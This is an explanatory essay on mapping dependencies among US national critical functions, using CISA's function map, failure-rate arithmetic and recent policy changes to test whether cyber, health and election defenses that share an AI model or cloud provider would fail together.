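# Mapping the dependencies of national critical functions to test whether defenses are independent

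## When separate defenses share a hidden dependency

Dependency mapping traces what a system, organization or public function needs to work, and what those things need in turn. Engineers use it to find weak points in nuclear reactors, and financial regulators use it to find the technology firms that many banks rely on. It can also be used to test whether a country's defenses against different threats would fail separately or all together. A defense here means any organized effort, military or civilian, to prevent, detect or respond to a class of threat.

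Suppose a country's cybersecurity agency sorts intrusion alerts, its health agency scans hospital reports for unusual clusters of illness, and its election office looks for networks of fake accounts. Each has its own budget, staff and contractor. But all three contractors' products send their text to the same AI model and wait for its reply.

Neither the agencies nor their contractors can easily see that their defenses rely on the same model. Each agency knows its contractor, and each contractor knows which model it calls but not who else calls it. *The AI Resilience Gap* (2026), a paper about AI in the financial sector, describes the same problem among firms, which acquire a shared dependency that none of them can see from its own position or fix with its own controls. Asking the model's developer may not help much. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), developers,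 regulators and policymakers all have trouble tracking which applications a given model supports.

Even after a failure, it can remain unclear whether systems share a hidden dependency. On the morning of September 3, 2026, ChatGPT, Claude and Grok, three AI services from competing companies, all went down. Outages are common, but Walker (2026), in *Widespread AI outage underway*, called it unusual for all three to fail at once. According to Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026), OpenAI reported a routing error at ChatGPT, and Anthropic attributed Claude's trouble to an infrastructure issue. SpaceXAI, which develops Grok, confirmed an outage at its compute center in Memphis, Tennessee, and apologized to its "impacted compute partners."

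OpenAI's routing error sounds like a separate fault. Anthropic's explanation is vague enough to fit either a separate fault or a shared one. Three months earlier, *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) had reported that Anthropic was renting a whole data center from SpaceX for $1.25 billion a month, which makes a link between the Claude and Grok failures plausible but not established. The providers named no common cause, and CircleID's *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Suffer Overlapping Service Outages* left open whether the overlap was coincidence or the result of an unseen shared dependency.

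### Basic terms

A dependency is a relation in which one function, system or organization needs another in order to work. *What are dependencies and why should I care?*, a primer from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), gives the example of a water facility that needs chemicals and electricity from outside providers. An organization can also depend on data that others produce or rules that others make. Sometimes a dependency comes from location alone, as when gas, electric and water lines run along the same strip of land and a single disruption can cut them all.

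A shared dependency is something that two or more defense programs need, whether or not their operators know it. For example, a flood-warning service and an ambulance dispatcher share a dependency if they use the same telephone network.

Several things can be down at the same time for different reasons. *Interdependence Across the National Critical Functions* (Prier, Strong and Welburn, 2023), a RAND Corporation working paper, gives everyday examples. In a common-cause failure, one cause affects several components directly, as when a river floods all the houses on its floodplain. In a cascading failure, the failure spreads from one component to those that depend on it, as it can along power lines. Failures can also coincide by chance, as when two cars in unrelated crashes hit transformers on the north and south sides of a city and the whole city loses power.

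Coincidental failures and failures with a shared cause can look identical from the outside. *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that technical problems struck Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase, Apple, the Federal Aviation Administration and the National Security Agency in November 2026. The Trump administration said there was "zero" indication of a link, which may well be right, but the dates alone could not show whether there was one. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of how AI-related failures might spread, likewise says that correlation alone does not demonstrate a cascade among services that share automated components. Telling the cases apart requires knowing what each system was relying on when it stopped.

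People often confuse the two standard protections, redundancy and diversity. Redundancy means having more than one way to do a job, such as two identical electric pumps, but a blackout stops both. Diversity means having ways that differ enough that one cause is unlikely to disable them all, such as a diesel pump beside an electric one. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA)'s 2022 glossary lists differences that can count toward diversity, including different working principles, operating conditions, manufacturers and design teams.

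The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) concluded from the operating record of commercial reactors that common-cause failures contribute significantly to the unavailability of safety systems, because they can defeat the redundancy built into those systems.

Diverse defenses can still share a dependency. *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* (2026), a study of protection at the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva, describes monitoring systems that detect problems in physically different ways. One kind tracks the powering of the magnets, and another detects particles lost from the beam. But different monitors may rely on the same equipment to dump the beam after they raise the alarm. Three agencies with three vendors can also share a dependency without intending to.

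### The arithmetic of failing together

If each of the three programs fails on 10% of the occasions when the country needs it, and the failures are independent, all three fail together on 0.1% of those occasions (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001).

Now let the three programs share a model that fails on 2% of occasions and takes all of them down when it does. Hold each program's total failure rate at 10%, so that no program's individual record changes. The remaining failures must then come from each program's own faults. If *r* is the rate of those faults when the shared model is working, then 0.02 + 0.98*r* = 0.10, which makes *r* about 8.16%. *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* gives a formula for the joint failure of two barriers with a common cause, and extending it to three gives:

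joint failure rate = 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.0816³ ≈ 0.0205

That is 2.05%, about twenty times the independent figure. Nearly all of it comes from the shared model, and the three programs failing through separate faults add only about 0.05 percentage points.

The numbers are illustrative, and a real shared service might be far more reliable. But even one that failed on 0.1% of occasions would roughly double the joint failure rate, to 0.2%.

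An inspector who tested each program alone would find a 10% failure rate with or without the shared model. But once one program has failed, the chance that the other two are down as well is 1% if the programs are independent and about 20% if they share the model. No amount of testing one program by itself will reveal this difference, because independence is a relation between programs. An audit of quality, which measures how often a program fails, therefore can't replace an audit of diversity, which measures how likely the others are to have failed when one has.

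The two audits can also lead to opposite recommendations. If all three agencies halved the rate of their own faults, a large and expensive improvement, each program's total failure rate would drop from 10% to about 6%, but the joint rate would barely move, from 2.05% to 2.01%. If instead only the third program changed, switching to a worse but unrelated system that fails 20% of the time, the joint rate would fall to about 0.53%.

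Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, make a similar argument about AI safety techniques. If ten safeguards each fail 10% of the time and their failures are independent, all ten fail together once in ten billion times. If their failures are perfectly correlated, they still fail together 10% of the time, which is ten times as often as a single safeguard with a 1% failure rate. They conclude that researchers should often prefer a technique that fails more often but whose failures are less correlated with those of the others.

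A reasonable objection to applying this to defense programs is that a country cares about more than joint failure. Most outbreaks don't coincide with a major cyberattack, and a health agency with the worse system would miss more of them. Whether greater independence is worth that loss depends on how much worse the system is and how bad a simultaneous failure would be. An audit can provide the joint failure rate, or at least show that the defenses share a dependency, but that isn't enough to decide whether the trade is worth making.

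### Four ways a shared model or cloud can disable its users

The 2% in the example covered failure of any kind. An AI model or a cloud service can fail in at least four ways, and precautions against one may do nothing about another.

The simplest failure is an outage, when the service stops responding. Everyone notices, and the interruption is often short. For example, some of Grok's services were down for about three and a half hours on September 3. Agencies can prepare by arranging a second provider or by keeping staff who still know how to do the work by hand.

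Compromise means that an attacker has gained control of the shared service or found a way to exploit it. Sharing the service makes this more likely. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) models a population of financial firms whose AI agents all depend on one provider. The provider becomes a more valuable target as more firms depend on it, and past a certain number of firms, a rational attacker concentrates on it. The parameters are illustrative, but the model's structure invalidates any calculation that treats the 2% as fixed, because each additional program makes the shared service a better target. An attacker can also choose when to act, and would presumably choose a time when the programs matter.

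An organization can lose access to a service that still works for others. A vendor can change its terms, drop a product or go bankrupt, and a government can order its own agencies to stop using a supplier, as the Pentagon did with one AI model in 2026. Uptime statistics don't measure this risk, and spare servers at the same vendor don't protect against it.

In the last event, the model gives every user the same wrong answer, even though it is running and nobody has tampered with it. For example, it might classify a new style of deceptive writing as harmless, so that the cybersecurity agency lets through a phishing email and the election office lets through a fake post. Engineers would call this a common-mode failure, the IAEA's term for a common-cause failure in which the components all fail in the same way.

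It is also the hardest of the four to notice, because no error message appears. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) describes how several AI agents built on one base model can all fail on the same unusual input, and their agreement then looks like evidence of reliability. An official who checked one program's conclusion against another's would be falsely reassured. Switching vendors might not fix the problem. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that separately developed models seem to process information in similar ways, so even models with no visible connection may share weaknesses.

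A map of dependencies may therefore identify some of these events and miss others. A list of suppliers would show that three programs buy from one AI company and so could all lose service or access at once. It would not show that two products with different names are built on the same base model. Recording which earlier models each product was built on would show this, but not that two unrelated models run in the same building.

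### Where to look

Dependence can sit at several layers, and programs that look separate at one may meet at another.

| Layer | What three programs might share there |
|---|---|
| Function | A general service such as electricity, internet routing or identity checks |
| Physical asset | A data center, a cable, a power substation |
| Organization | A contractor, an owner, a team that maintains the systems |
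| Subcontracting chain | A supplier behind their direct suppliers, such as the cloud company that all three contractors rent from |
| Model | A base model, its training data, or later fine-tuning, meaning extra training for a particular task |

Defenses that look separate at one layer can share a dependency at another. An agency that uses Claude and another that uses Grok have different vendors and models, so a search by organization or by model would show two separate defenses. A search of the subcontracting chain would show that Anthropic rents computing capacity from SpaceX. As an example of a physical dependency, Prier and colleagues cite internet cables that a builder ran through an existing sewer tunnel to avoid digging a new one, which tied internet service to the condition of the sewer.

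Existing methods each cover one or more of these layers. CISA's map of National Critical Functions, 55 functions of government and industry whose loss would seriously harm the United States, starts at the top layer. Fault trees, logic diagrams that trace an unwanted event down to the combinations of failures behind it, can pass through several layers, as far down as the analyst's knowledge goes. The European Union's register of financial firms' technology suppliers follows contracts into the subcontracting chain. Inventories of AI systems and bills of materials, which are machine-readable lists of a product's components, are attempts to reach the model.

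## How CISA turned 55 national functions into a dependency map

CISA published its list of National Critical Functions (NCFs) in April 2019. CISA's *Decompositions of National Critical Functions* explains that earlier risk management looked at individual assets, such as a dam or a refinery, without tracing how the loss of one would spread. The list instead starts from the work the country needs done, regardless of who does it or what equipment they use. CISA's *National Critical Functions* defines NCFs as functions of government and the private sector so vital that their "disruption, corruption, or dysfunction" would have a debilitating effect on security, the economy, or public health or safety.

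That wording covers more than outages. A disease-surveillance program that stays online but misses an outbreak is dysfunctional, so the definition could also cover a shared AI model that gives all its users the same wrong answer.

CISA sorts the functions into four groups, and GAO, the auditing arm of Congress, gives the size of each.

| Group | Number | What the functions do | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
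| Connect | 9 | Carry data and signals | Internet routing, satellite access, positioning and timing |
| Distribute | 9 | Move goods, people and utilities | Electricity distribution, air and rail transport, pipelines |
| Manage | 24 | Protect national security and public health and safety | Elections, medical care, law enforcement, identity management |
| Supply | 13 | Provide materials, goods and services | Water, food, chemicals, information technology |

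Most of these functions are things that a defense protects, but a few are defenses themselves. The clearest examples are "Perform Cyber Incident Management Capabilities" and "Prepare for and Manage Emergencies", but "Provide Public Safety" and "Enforce Law" also count. All four are in the "manage" group.

The three imaginary agencies that share an AI model do not all fit neatly into the list. Sorting intrusion alerts belongs under cyber incident management, and scanning hospital reports would presumably come under "Support Community Health." The election office's search for fake accounts doesn't clearly match any function, though "Conduct Elections" is the nearest. *Status Update on the National Critical Functions* (Kolasky, 2021) includes disinformation among the threats to the functions, alongside pandemics and terrorism, but the list has no separate function for countering it.

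### Breaking each function into smaller ones

An NCF such as "Supply Water" is too broad for detailed analysis, so CISA broke each one into the smaller functions needed to perform it, a method engineers call functional decomposition. *A Risk Assessment and Reduction Approach for National Critical Infrastructure* (Reinhardt, Secor and colleagues, 2022) gives a simplified example. Supplying drinking water requires sourcing fresh water, storing it, treating it and distributing it. Those tasks break down further into functions such as pumping and testing for contaminants. Near the lowest level, an analyst can link functions to types of equipment, such as reservoirs and pumping stations.

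By December 2021, the work had identified 3,319 subfunctions, according to Kolasky, who then led the CISA center responsible for the map. Of these, 294 were primary, or about five for each NCF, and 1,059 were secondary. Nearly 60% lay below the second level, at depths that CISA had reached for only some of the functions. Reinhardt and colleagues later gave the total as more than 3,500 nodes.

The first version was inconsistent. Secor, Koolman and colleagues (2024) write in *Implementation of a Holistic Risk Framework for Critical Infrastructure* that teams worked with very limited guidance from 2019 to mid-2022. Several research teams worked on different functions, while experts from government and industry advised on definitions. Some teams broke functions into smaller functions, but others tended to list equipment, and CISA had trouble combining the results.

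A common mistake was to divide a system into kinds. Water supply, for example, might become drinking water, irrigation water and gray water. All three need pumping, so the pumping node appears three times, and adding a new kind of system may mean redrawing the whole tree. The early pipeline decomposition seems to have had this flaw, since its 91 subfunctions all branched from two at the top, transporting liquids and transporting gases.

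For the second round, CISA had every team use one method, which Secor and colleagues adapted from a design theory called function-behavior-structure. The theory separates what a thing is for, what it does and what it consists of. A kettle is for providing hot water, it heats what someone pours into it, and it consists of a vessel and a heating element. Applied to an NCF, the method produces four levels:

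| Level | What it contains | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The NCF | Produce and Provide Agricultural Products and Services |
| 2 | The actions needed to achieve it | Perform Agricultural Production |
| 3 | The expected behaviors of each action | Operate Production |
| 4 | The operations that systems carry out | Distribute Water for Raw Product |

At the second level, every NCF must include one action for management and another for regulations, standards, licensing and agreements. At the third level, every action divides into the same four behaviors: "operate", which covers the work itself, and "maintain", "support" and "connect", which keep that work going.

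CISA also standardized the language. Teams had to choose from a fixed list of defined verbs, and a language-processing program helped check their entries against the rules. They met regularly and sometimes reopened an earlier decomposition when a new one turned up something it had missed.

### Drawing the arrows

Analysts turn the decompositions into a dependency map by recording what depends on what. CISA stores the map as a graph, a set of points (nodes) joined by arrows (edges). If B depends on A, the arrow runs from A to B. Analysts follow the arrows forward to find what a failure would damage, and backward to find what a function relies on.

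Within a single NCF, some arrows run up the tree from subfunctions to the functions that depend on them, such as from "Distribute Water for Raw Product" to "Operate Production." Others run sideways between operations at the fourth level. For example, one might run from storing water to distributing it. Labels on the arrows give the type of dependency (compositional, transactional or procedural) and any logical conditions that apply.

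To draw arrows between different NCFs, the teams listed the resources that each NCF provides and requires, such as electricity, transportation or communication. Wherever one NCF provided what another required, they drew an arrow and recorded the resource on it. If "Distribute Electricity" provides power and "Supply Water" requires it, an arrow runs from the first to the second.

This was consistent but also picked up many indirect and slow-acting dependencies. CISA therefore kept an edge between NCFs only if the dependency was direct, had a high impact and took effect within a week.

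Leaving out indirect dependencies loses little information, because an analyst can recover them by following two direct edges in a row. The one-week limit loses more, because it excludes slower effects. Reinhardt and colleagues describe how a pipeline stoppage could eventually ground emergency vehicles, but only after the region had used up its fuel reserves. If a hosted AI model stopped responding, the effects would appear within seconds, well inside the limit. If a vendor stopped updating a model that screens for malicious software, the damage might take months to show, and the map would omit that edge.

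The high-impact test can also miss shared dependencies because it is applied to one link at a time. If twelve functions each use the same translation model for a small part of their work, the model may be a minor dependency for each function. The filter would then remove all twelve edges, even if the country as a whole depends heavily on the model.

These edges join whole NCFs, which is a bigger difficulty for testing independence. In an early trial with the pipeline function, Reinhardt and colleagues found that 18 NCFs depended on it directly and all 55 depended on it within three links. Wastewater management, for instance, depended on pipelines through fuel storage. Pipelines themselves depended on 33 NCFs.

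Any two defenses will share dependencies on a graph that dense, so an auditor learns almost nothing from finding that they do. The trial used the early data, and the later filter may have removed some edges. But an auditor still can't tell from an edge between two NCFs which operation needs the resource. In 2024, Secor and colleagues listed links between the operations of different NCFs as future work.

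### From a cornfield to a national function

CISA wants to combine the functional view with two others. An asset view records which facilities exist, where they are and what they depend on. An entity view records who owns, operates and regulates those facilities.

The facilities come from the All-Hazards Analysis dataset, which Idaho National Laboratory developed. It holds the locations of more than two million facilities and details such as their owners and operators. *A Functional All-Hazard Approach to Critical Infrastructure Dependency Analysis* describes the laboratory's method, which also treats infrastructure as a directed graph, with arrows between facilities like those between functions. Secor and colleagues give the example of a wastewater plant that sends treated water through pumping stations to a power plant, which sends electricity to substations. Each arrow can have a type,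 a strength and a level of confidence.

CISA connected two million facilities to several thousand subfunctions through the Infrastructure Data Taxonomy, a catalog of facility types that the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) created so that agencies and companies would use the same names. DHS's *Infrastructure Data Taxonomy, Version 4* (2011) begins with 18 sectors and goes down as many as five levels.

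An irrigated corn farm shows how the taxonomy connects to an NCF, although the pairing of class and operation here is illustrative. The taxonomy places the farm in the class "Corn Farm," under Agriculture and Food, then Supply, then Crop Production, then Oilseed and Grain Farm. A farm of that class waters its crops, so the class connects to the operation "Distribute Water for Raw Product." That operation leads up through "Operate Production" and "Perform Agricultural Production" to the NCF for agriculture. If a flood closes the farm, an analyst can follow the path up to see which national function is affected. An analyst who started from the NCF and followed the path down would get a list of farms.

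CISA required every operation to link to at least one class, each link to join the lowest levels of the two trees, and each linked class to carry out the operation directly. The last rule keeps the links simple but excludes suppliers. If software in a distant data center set the farm's irrigation schedule, the data center would not count as distributing water. It could appear on the map only as a facility the farm depends on.

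The map already includes some defenses as physical places. The taxonomy has classes for emergency call centers, emergency operations centers and intelligence fusion centers.

### What analysts can ask

Analysts work with all this through a web application, the Suite of Tools for the Analysis of Risk (STAR). According to CISA's *NISAC Performers and Projects* (2022), the plan was for it to bring together more than 20 existing tools. Secor and colleagues list eight questions that analysts can use it to answer, with water as the example:

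1. Which water facilities are in a given area?
2. What other infrastructure connects to one of them?
3. How would the failure of that facility affect the connected systems?
4. What is the shortest path by which a failure could travel between two facilities?
5. Which facility matters most by various measures of its place in the network?
6. Which NCFs does that facility support?
7. How would its failure spread across the NCFs?
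8. What reports are available on the NCF directly tied to it?

None of the eight asks what several defenses have in common, which is what an audit of independence needs to find out. The graph could answer that too. For each defense *d*, let *U*(*d*) be the set of everything upstream of it, meaning every node from which some chain of arrows leads to *d*. The shared dependencies of three defenses are then the nodes that appear in all three sets:

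shared dependencies = *U*(cyber) ∩ *U*(health) ∩ *U*(elections)

A computer can work this out quickly even for millions of nodes. The result would be a list of candidates, since a defense with a working substitute might survive losing something upstream. The list would include the shared AI model only if someone had entered it in the map.

Probabilities are harder. Reinhardt and colleagues proposed estimating risk with a chain of matrices, a technique from nuclear safety analysis:

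likelihood of each consequence = *φTVC*

Here *φ* lists the probabilities of different kinds of threat. The matrix *T* gives the chance that each threat leads to each kind of compromise, *V* the chance that each compromise leads to each disruption, and *C* the chance that each disruption leads to each consequence. Analysts have to limit how many situations they include so that the matrices stay manageable. Reinhardt and colleagues acknowledge that this distorts the results but say it is probably necessary.

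The distortion could be severe for simultaneous failures. The rows of each matrix add up to one, so the situations in it must be mutually exclusive, and "cyber and health programs both down" needs its own entry. Three programs have eight combinations of working and failed, and twenty have more than a million. Listing only single failures saves space but assumes that joint failures never happen.

CISA was moving STAR's software tools to a platform that runs in Amazon's cloud for government customers, according to HigherGov's *Modeling Capability Transition Environment (MCTE) Support*, a repost of a federal contract forecast. If that shared cloud failed, analysts might lose the map just when they needed it.

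### Swapping one AI model for another

The function layer doesn't show whether an operation uses AI, or which company's model it uses. For example, the health agency's program might have an operation called "Analyze Hospital Reports," in which staff at first read the reports themselves. If the agency then bought software that uses one company's AI model, and a year later switched to another company's, the operation would keep the same name, place in the tree and arrows.

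Suppose one country's cyber, health and election programs use three unrelated models, while another country's all use the same one. Both countries perform the same operations, so their function graphs are identical. But in the earlier arithmetic, all three programs were about twenty times more likely to fail together when they shared a model. No analysis of the function graph alone could tell the two countries apart, and adding levels of decomposition wouldn't help as long as each level still described only what has to be done.

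CISA chose this deliberately. Secor and colleagues write that functional networks should capture what a function requires "rather than how it's done," and they have good reasons. A map built this way doesn't go out of date whenever a technology changes, and in theory the same map could serve a town, a state or another country. Weinstock, in *Generation and Application of NCF Data Network Layers for Risk Analysis*, counts it as a strength that the standard method readily accommodates new technologies, which it does because nobody has to name them.

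CISA could add AI to the resources it matches between functions, alongside electricity and communication. This would be worth doing because it would show which functions have come to need AI. But each edge would record only the kind of resource, not its source, so the map wouldn't show whether two functions that need AI use the same model, just as it wouldn't show whether two that need electricity draw it from the same power station.

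CISA was aware of the general problem. The vulnerabilities Kolasky lists include "dependence on a common technology" and provision by few entities, and he notes that certain operating systems help deliver most of the NCFs. He suggests judging such a dependency by its pervasiveness, or how widely the functions rely on it. But an analyst has to know about the common technology first.

*Systems Analysis at Sandia National Labs* (Griffith, 2023) describes a Sandia study of an attack on the wireless networks that large farms use to manage their equipment. The team assumed that the attacker had compromised the networks, then used the decompositions to trace which farming and food functions would suffer. Once somebody had found a shared AI model, the function data could similarly show what its failure would affect.

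### A catalog from 2011

Implementation belongs in the other two layers, so an AI model or a cloud service should be listed among the assets. To be listed, it needs a class in the taxonomy. DHS issued version 4 of the taxonomy in June 2011, before most agencies had moved to the cloud and more than a decade before ChatGPT was released.

The taxonomy's Information Technology sector has no class for cloud services or AI models, though three classes in the taxonomy come close. "IT Management Service" covers facilities for outsourced computing, including managed data centers and hosted applications. "Business Software Production" covers facilities where companies make software for purposes such as data analysis and forecasting. "Data Center" is in the Communications sector, and its description mentions data entry and a "data library."

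An analyst could make many facilities fit these classes. A cloud company's buildings, for example, would fit under IT management or data centers. Identity services have their own class, for facilities that authenticate users, so the taxonomy can record at least one kind of hidden dependency that several programs might share.

AI models fit badly because the entries describe facilities. The sector's introduction mentions "virtual systems and networks," but the classes below it mostly begin with words such as "facilities that support." A model is a file of numbers that can run in many buildings at once, including other companies' buildings. Filing it under software production would put the developer's offices on the map, but the model might keep running elsewhere if those offices burned down. A serious flaw in the model, however, would be present in every copy.

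CISA has known for years that the catalog is old, and it began an update in April 2021, according to its *Infrastructure Data Taxonomy*. In 2024 Secor and colleagues described version 5 as an ongoing project and expected to revise the links to the functions when it was complete. CISA's website still listed version 4 as current in September 2025, and there is no sign that version 5 has come out since, so it is unknown whether it will have classes for cloud services or AI models.

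The layer of organizations is further behind and was still only planned in 2024. At that point, the map recorded owners and operators as details attached to each facility, which is enough to find every data center that belongs to one company but would not identify tenants. For example, the map would list SpaceX as the owner of the data center that it rents to Anthropic, but would not connect that data center to an agency using Claude.

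### What the map would need

CISA could keep the function layer and add most of what is missing beneath it. The map already has edges for one asset depending on another, so it mainly lacks nodes. For the health agency, a complete chain might run from the outbreak program to the contractor's application, then to the AI model, the service that runs the model, the cloud region and the data center. Once all three agencies had such chains, the search for common upstream nodes would find the model.

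A shared model needs more than one node because it can fail its users in different ways. An outage affects the service that runs the model, so users who reach the same model through another cloud company may not be affected. A wrong answer comes from the model itself, so the problem exists on every host. Loss of access depends on the company that controls the license. The service, the model and the company each need their own node, and the model's node should also link to any earlier models its developer built it from.

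The programs also need their own nodes, because thousands of organizations perform a function like "Support Community Health" and an auditor has to know about one agency's outbreak detector. Edges would also have to record alternatives. A program that needs either model A *or* model B is much less vulnerable than one that needs both, but an arrow from each model to the program looks the same in either case. CISA already attaches logical conditions to edges within an NCF and could extend them to assets.

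CISA had been revising the taxonomy for more than four years without publishing a replacement, while a contractor can switch AI models in an afternoon. The taxonomy should therefore have general classes, such as "hosted AI model," and leave names, versions and dates to the asset records, which are easier to change.

Filling in those records would be harder than designing them. An analyst can find a power station on a satellite photograph and look up its owner, but can't see from outside which model a contractor's software calls. CISA would have to get that information from the contractor and, for dependencies further down the chain, from the contractor's suppliers.

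## What the function map has been used for, and where it stands in 2026

Before CISA mapped functions, DHS tried to list assets. Its National Asset Database grew from 160 entries in 2003 to 77,069 in 2006, after DHS asked the states to nominate assets without setting a standard method. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Critical Infrastructure* (2026), the department's inspector general found petting zoos and water parks in the database along with nuclear plants and dams. San Francisco had entered its entire light rail system as one asset, while New York City had entered subway stations separately. The inspector general also found no assurance that the database included the truly critical assets.

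In 2007 Congress required a separate, classified list of assets whose loss would cause a national or regional catastrophe. DHS came to judge nominations by four kinds of harm: deaths, economic loss, the length of mass evacuations and damage to national security. This list was much shorter, with 1,404 assets in May 2021, 88 of them in the top tier. It also helped determine which states received preparedness grants, according to GAO's *Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2022).

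But nine of the 12 CISA officials GAO interviewed, and all 10 of the outside stakeholders, questioned the list's relevance and usefulness, the news site MeriTalk reported. One complaint was that it didn't reflect the threat of cyberattacks. Some states had stopped sending nominations, and several said they lacked the expertise to model what would happen if a complex system failed.

The list was even less suited to finding shared dependencies. An AI model could qualify in principle, because the legal definition of critical infrastructure covers virtual systems as well as physical ones. But the harm from losing a model depends on who uses it. To nominate a model, a state official would already have to know that cyber, health and election programs all relied on it.

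### Tracing known disruptions

CISA's functions were meant to make up for such gaps by showing how one disruption leads to others. CISA used them to analyze the effects of COVID-19 on critical infrastructure and of the 2021 cyberattack on the Colonial Pipeline Company, according to HSToday's *Stakeholders Say CISA's Critical Infrastructure Prioritization Program Does Not Reflect the Cyber Threat*. The attack disrupted East Coast gasoline supplies for nearly a week.

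In both cases, analysts worked forward from a known disruption, whereas an audit of independence has to work backward from several defenses.

GAO found that most of the federal and nonfederal stakeholders it interviewed had no involvement with the functions framework, had not heard of it or did not understand its goals. They could not tell where their own organizations fit in or how the framework affected their planning. CISA officials replied that people with local operational duties were the least likely to know the national critical functions, which CISA meant for analyzing national and cross-sector risks. The officials acknowledged that CISA had to connect the framework better to its stakeholders' work.

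That reply is partly right, because a national analyst can use the map even if a county emergency manager doesn't know about it. But the map is missing details, such as which contractor's software runs on which cloud. The people who operate the systems are mainly the ones who know these details, and they have little reason to report them to a project they have never heard of. GAO recommended that CISA fully engage stakeholders and document the framework's goals and strategies, according to Industrial Cyber's *US watchdog detects shift in CISA's role from critical assets protection*.

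### Ranking functions by money

RAND's researchers used the NCFs to measure how closely functions depend on one another economically. Prier and colleagues matched many but not all of the functions to sectors of the economy. They then applied input-output analysis, which the economist Wassily Leontief developed to track what industries buy from one another.

The method starts with a table of what each industry needs. Suppose an economy has only two industries, telecom and finance:

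| To produce $1 of output | Telecom needs | Finance needs |
|---|---|---|
| From telecom | $0 | $0.20 |
| From finance | $0.10 | $0 |

Call this table *A*. Let *d* be what final customers want to buy from each industry, and *x* what each industry has to produce in total. Total output must cover the final customers' purchases and the industries' purchases from each other, so *x* = *Ax* + *d*. Solving for *x* gives Leontief's formula:

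*x* = (*I* − *A*)⁻¹*d*

Here *I* is the identity matrix, the matrix equivalent of the number 1. If final customers want $100 of telecom and $200 of finance, telecom has to produce about $142.86 and finance about $214.29. Finance uses the extra $42.86 of telecom, and telecom uses the extra $14.29 of finance.

A multiplier measures how much the whole economy's output rises when final customers buy one more dollar from an industry. In this example it is $1.22 for finance and $1.12 for telecom, because finance buys more from the other industry. RAND's multipliers count value added, which is roughly wages, profits and taxes, instead of total output. This avoids counting the same dollar again each time a half-finished product changes hands.

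In the ranking by Prier and colleagues, the functions near the top were two communications functions (the core network and radio access networks), capital markets and education. Education is more surprising than the others, since a country can close its schools for a week much more easily than it can shut off its water. The ranking measures how much economic activity is tied to a function, not how quickly its loss would cause harm.

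Multipliers can also understate dependence on a service that is cheap but indispensable. Suppose that finance needs only a fifth of a cent of telecom for each dollar of output, instead of 20 cents, but still can't operate without it. Finance's multiplier falls from 1.22 to 1.00, and telecom's from 1.12 to 1.10. Cutting the phone lines would still shut finance down, even though these multipliers suggest that the two industries barely depend on each other.

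Hosted AI models could easily fit this pattern. A health agency with a $20 million outbreak program might pay $40,000 a year for the model that reads its hospital reports, which is also a fifth of a cent per dollar. Losing the model would barely change the program's spending but might stop the program.

A multiplier also traces effects in the wrong direction for studying a supplier's failure. It follows purchases back to suppliers and shows how much more they sell when a customer grows, but when a supplier fails, the damage spreads to its customers. The table doesn't allow for substitutes either, because it assumes that each industry uses inputs in fixed proportions. Prier and colleagues note that rail can sometimes take over from a disrupted pipeline.

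Still, the study produced numbers that CISA's graph lacked, using data the government already collects. It could help an auditor decide which functions to examine first, but it can't show whether two programs buy from the same company, because it treats each sector as a single seller.

### From important assets to important companies

The Biden administration shifted attention toward companies in April 2024. In National Security Memorandum 22, it told CISA's director to identify "systemically important entities," organizations that control infrastructure whose disruption could cause cascading harm on a national scale. The government would use the list to set priorities, including for risk management requirements. The administration left federal agencies to work out how to choose the companies.

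Companies are a sensible unit for finding shared dependencies. A large cloud provider might own hundreds of buildings, none of which would rank high on a list of assets, even though the company as a whole supports a large share of the NCFs. A list of such companies wouldn't show which defense programs relied on each one, but an auditor would know which companies to ask.

Less than a year later, President Trump ordered a review of the memorandum. Executive Order 14239 of March 2025, *Achieving Efficiency Through State and Local Preparedness*, called for state and local governments to take a larger role in preparedness. It described the NCFs and five other federal frameworks as "overlapping and overbroad" and gave DHS a year to propose changes.

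The complaint has some basis. The other five frameworks include National Essential Functions, Emergency Support Functions and Community Lifelines, and a local official could understandably confuse them. GAO had already found in interviews that many of the people meant to benefit from the NCFs didn't understand them. But the frameworks serve different purposes, and the NCFs may still be useful to analysts even if they confuse local officials.

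The order's exclusion of disinformation policies is less prominent but matters more for comparing defenses. The order leaves these policies out of the review of critical infrastructure policy and sends them to a separate process under an earlier order on free speech. The officials reviewing cyber defenses therefore have no instruction to look at an election office's search for fake accounts. If the cyber defenses and that search used the same AI model, officials in either review would be unlikely to find out.

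### The argument over all-hazards planning

The order also directs agencies to move from an "all-hazards approach" to a "risk-informed approach." All-hazards planning builds general capacities, such as backup communications, that help in many kinds of emergency. It gained support after Hurricane Katrina in 2005, when critics argued that infrastructure policy had focused too much on terrorism.

The White House's *National Resilience Strategy* (2026), released in June, about a year late, sets out the administration's case for leaving the all-hazards approach. It argues that all-hazards policies deal with isolated emergencies instead of systemic disruption, and that disasters cost taxpayers more and more. When the federal government pays even for routine incidents, states have less reason to invest in their own protection. The administration wants to estimate risks, spend where the returns are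 highest, and have Washington handle only what states and companies can't. It also wants to base those estimates on realistic assessments instead of "extreme, speculative, or fantastical scenarios."

Much of this is reasonable. Money is limited, and a plan that treats every danger as equally urgent sets no priorities. Some observers also hoped the order would lead cities to take more responsibility and neighboring regions to work together.

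One advisory firm warned that property owners, residents, businesses and insurers would have to pay for whatever state and local governments left undone. The Congressional Research Service notes that the order doesn't explain in detail how the two approaches differ, and that all-hazards planning often already weighs likelihood, vulnerability and consequences. It adds that risk analysis has generally worked better at larger scale, so dividing the work among states could leave each with a narrower view.

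The critics have the stronger argument about shared dependencies. A state can inspect its own health program, but it can't discover that a federal cyber program uses the same model. The strategy calls for industry to "address single points of failure," but a company can address only the ones it can see. By the administration's own test, the federal government should be responsible for finding dependencies that cross states, agencies and companies.

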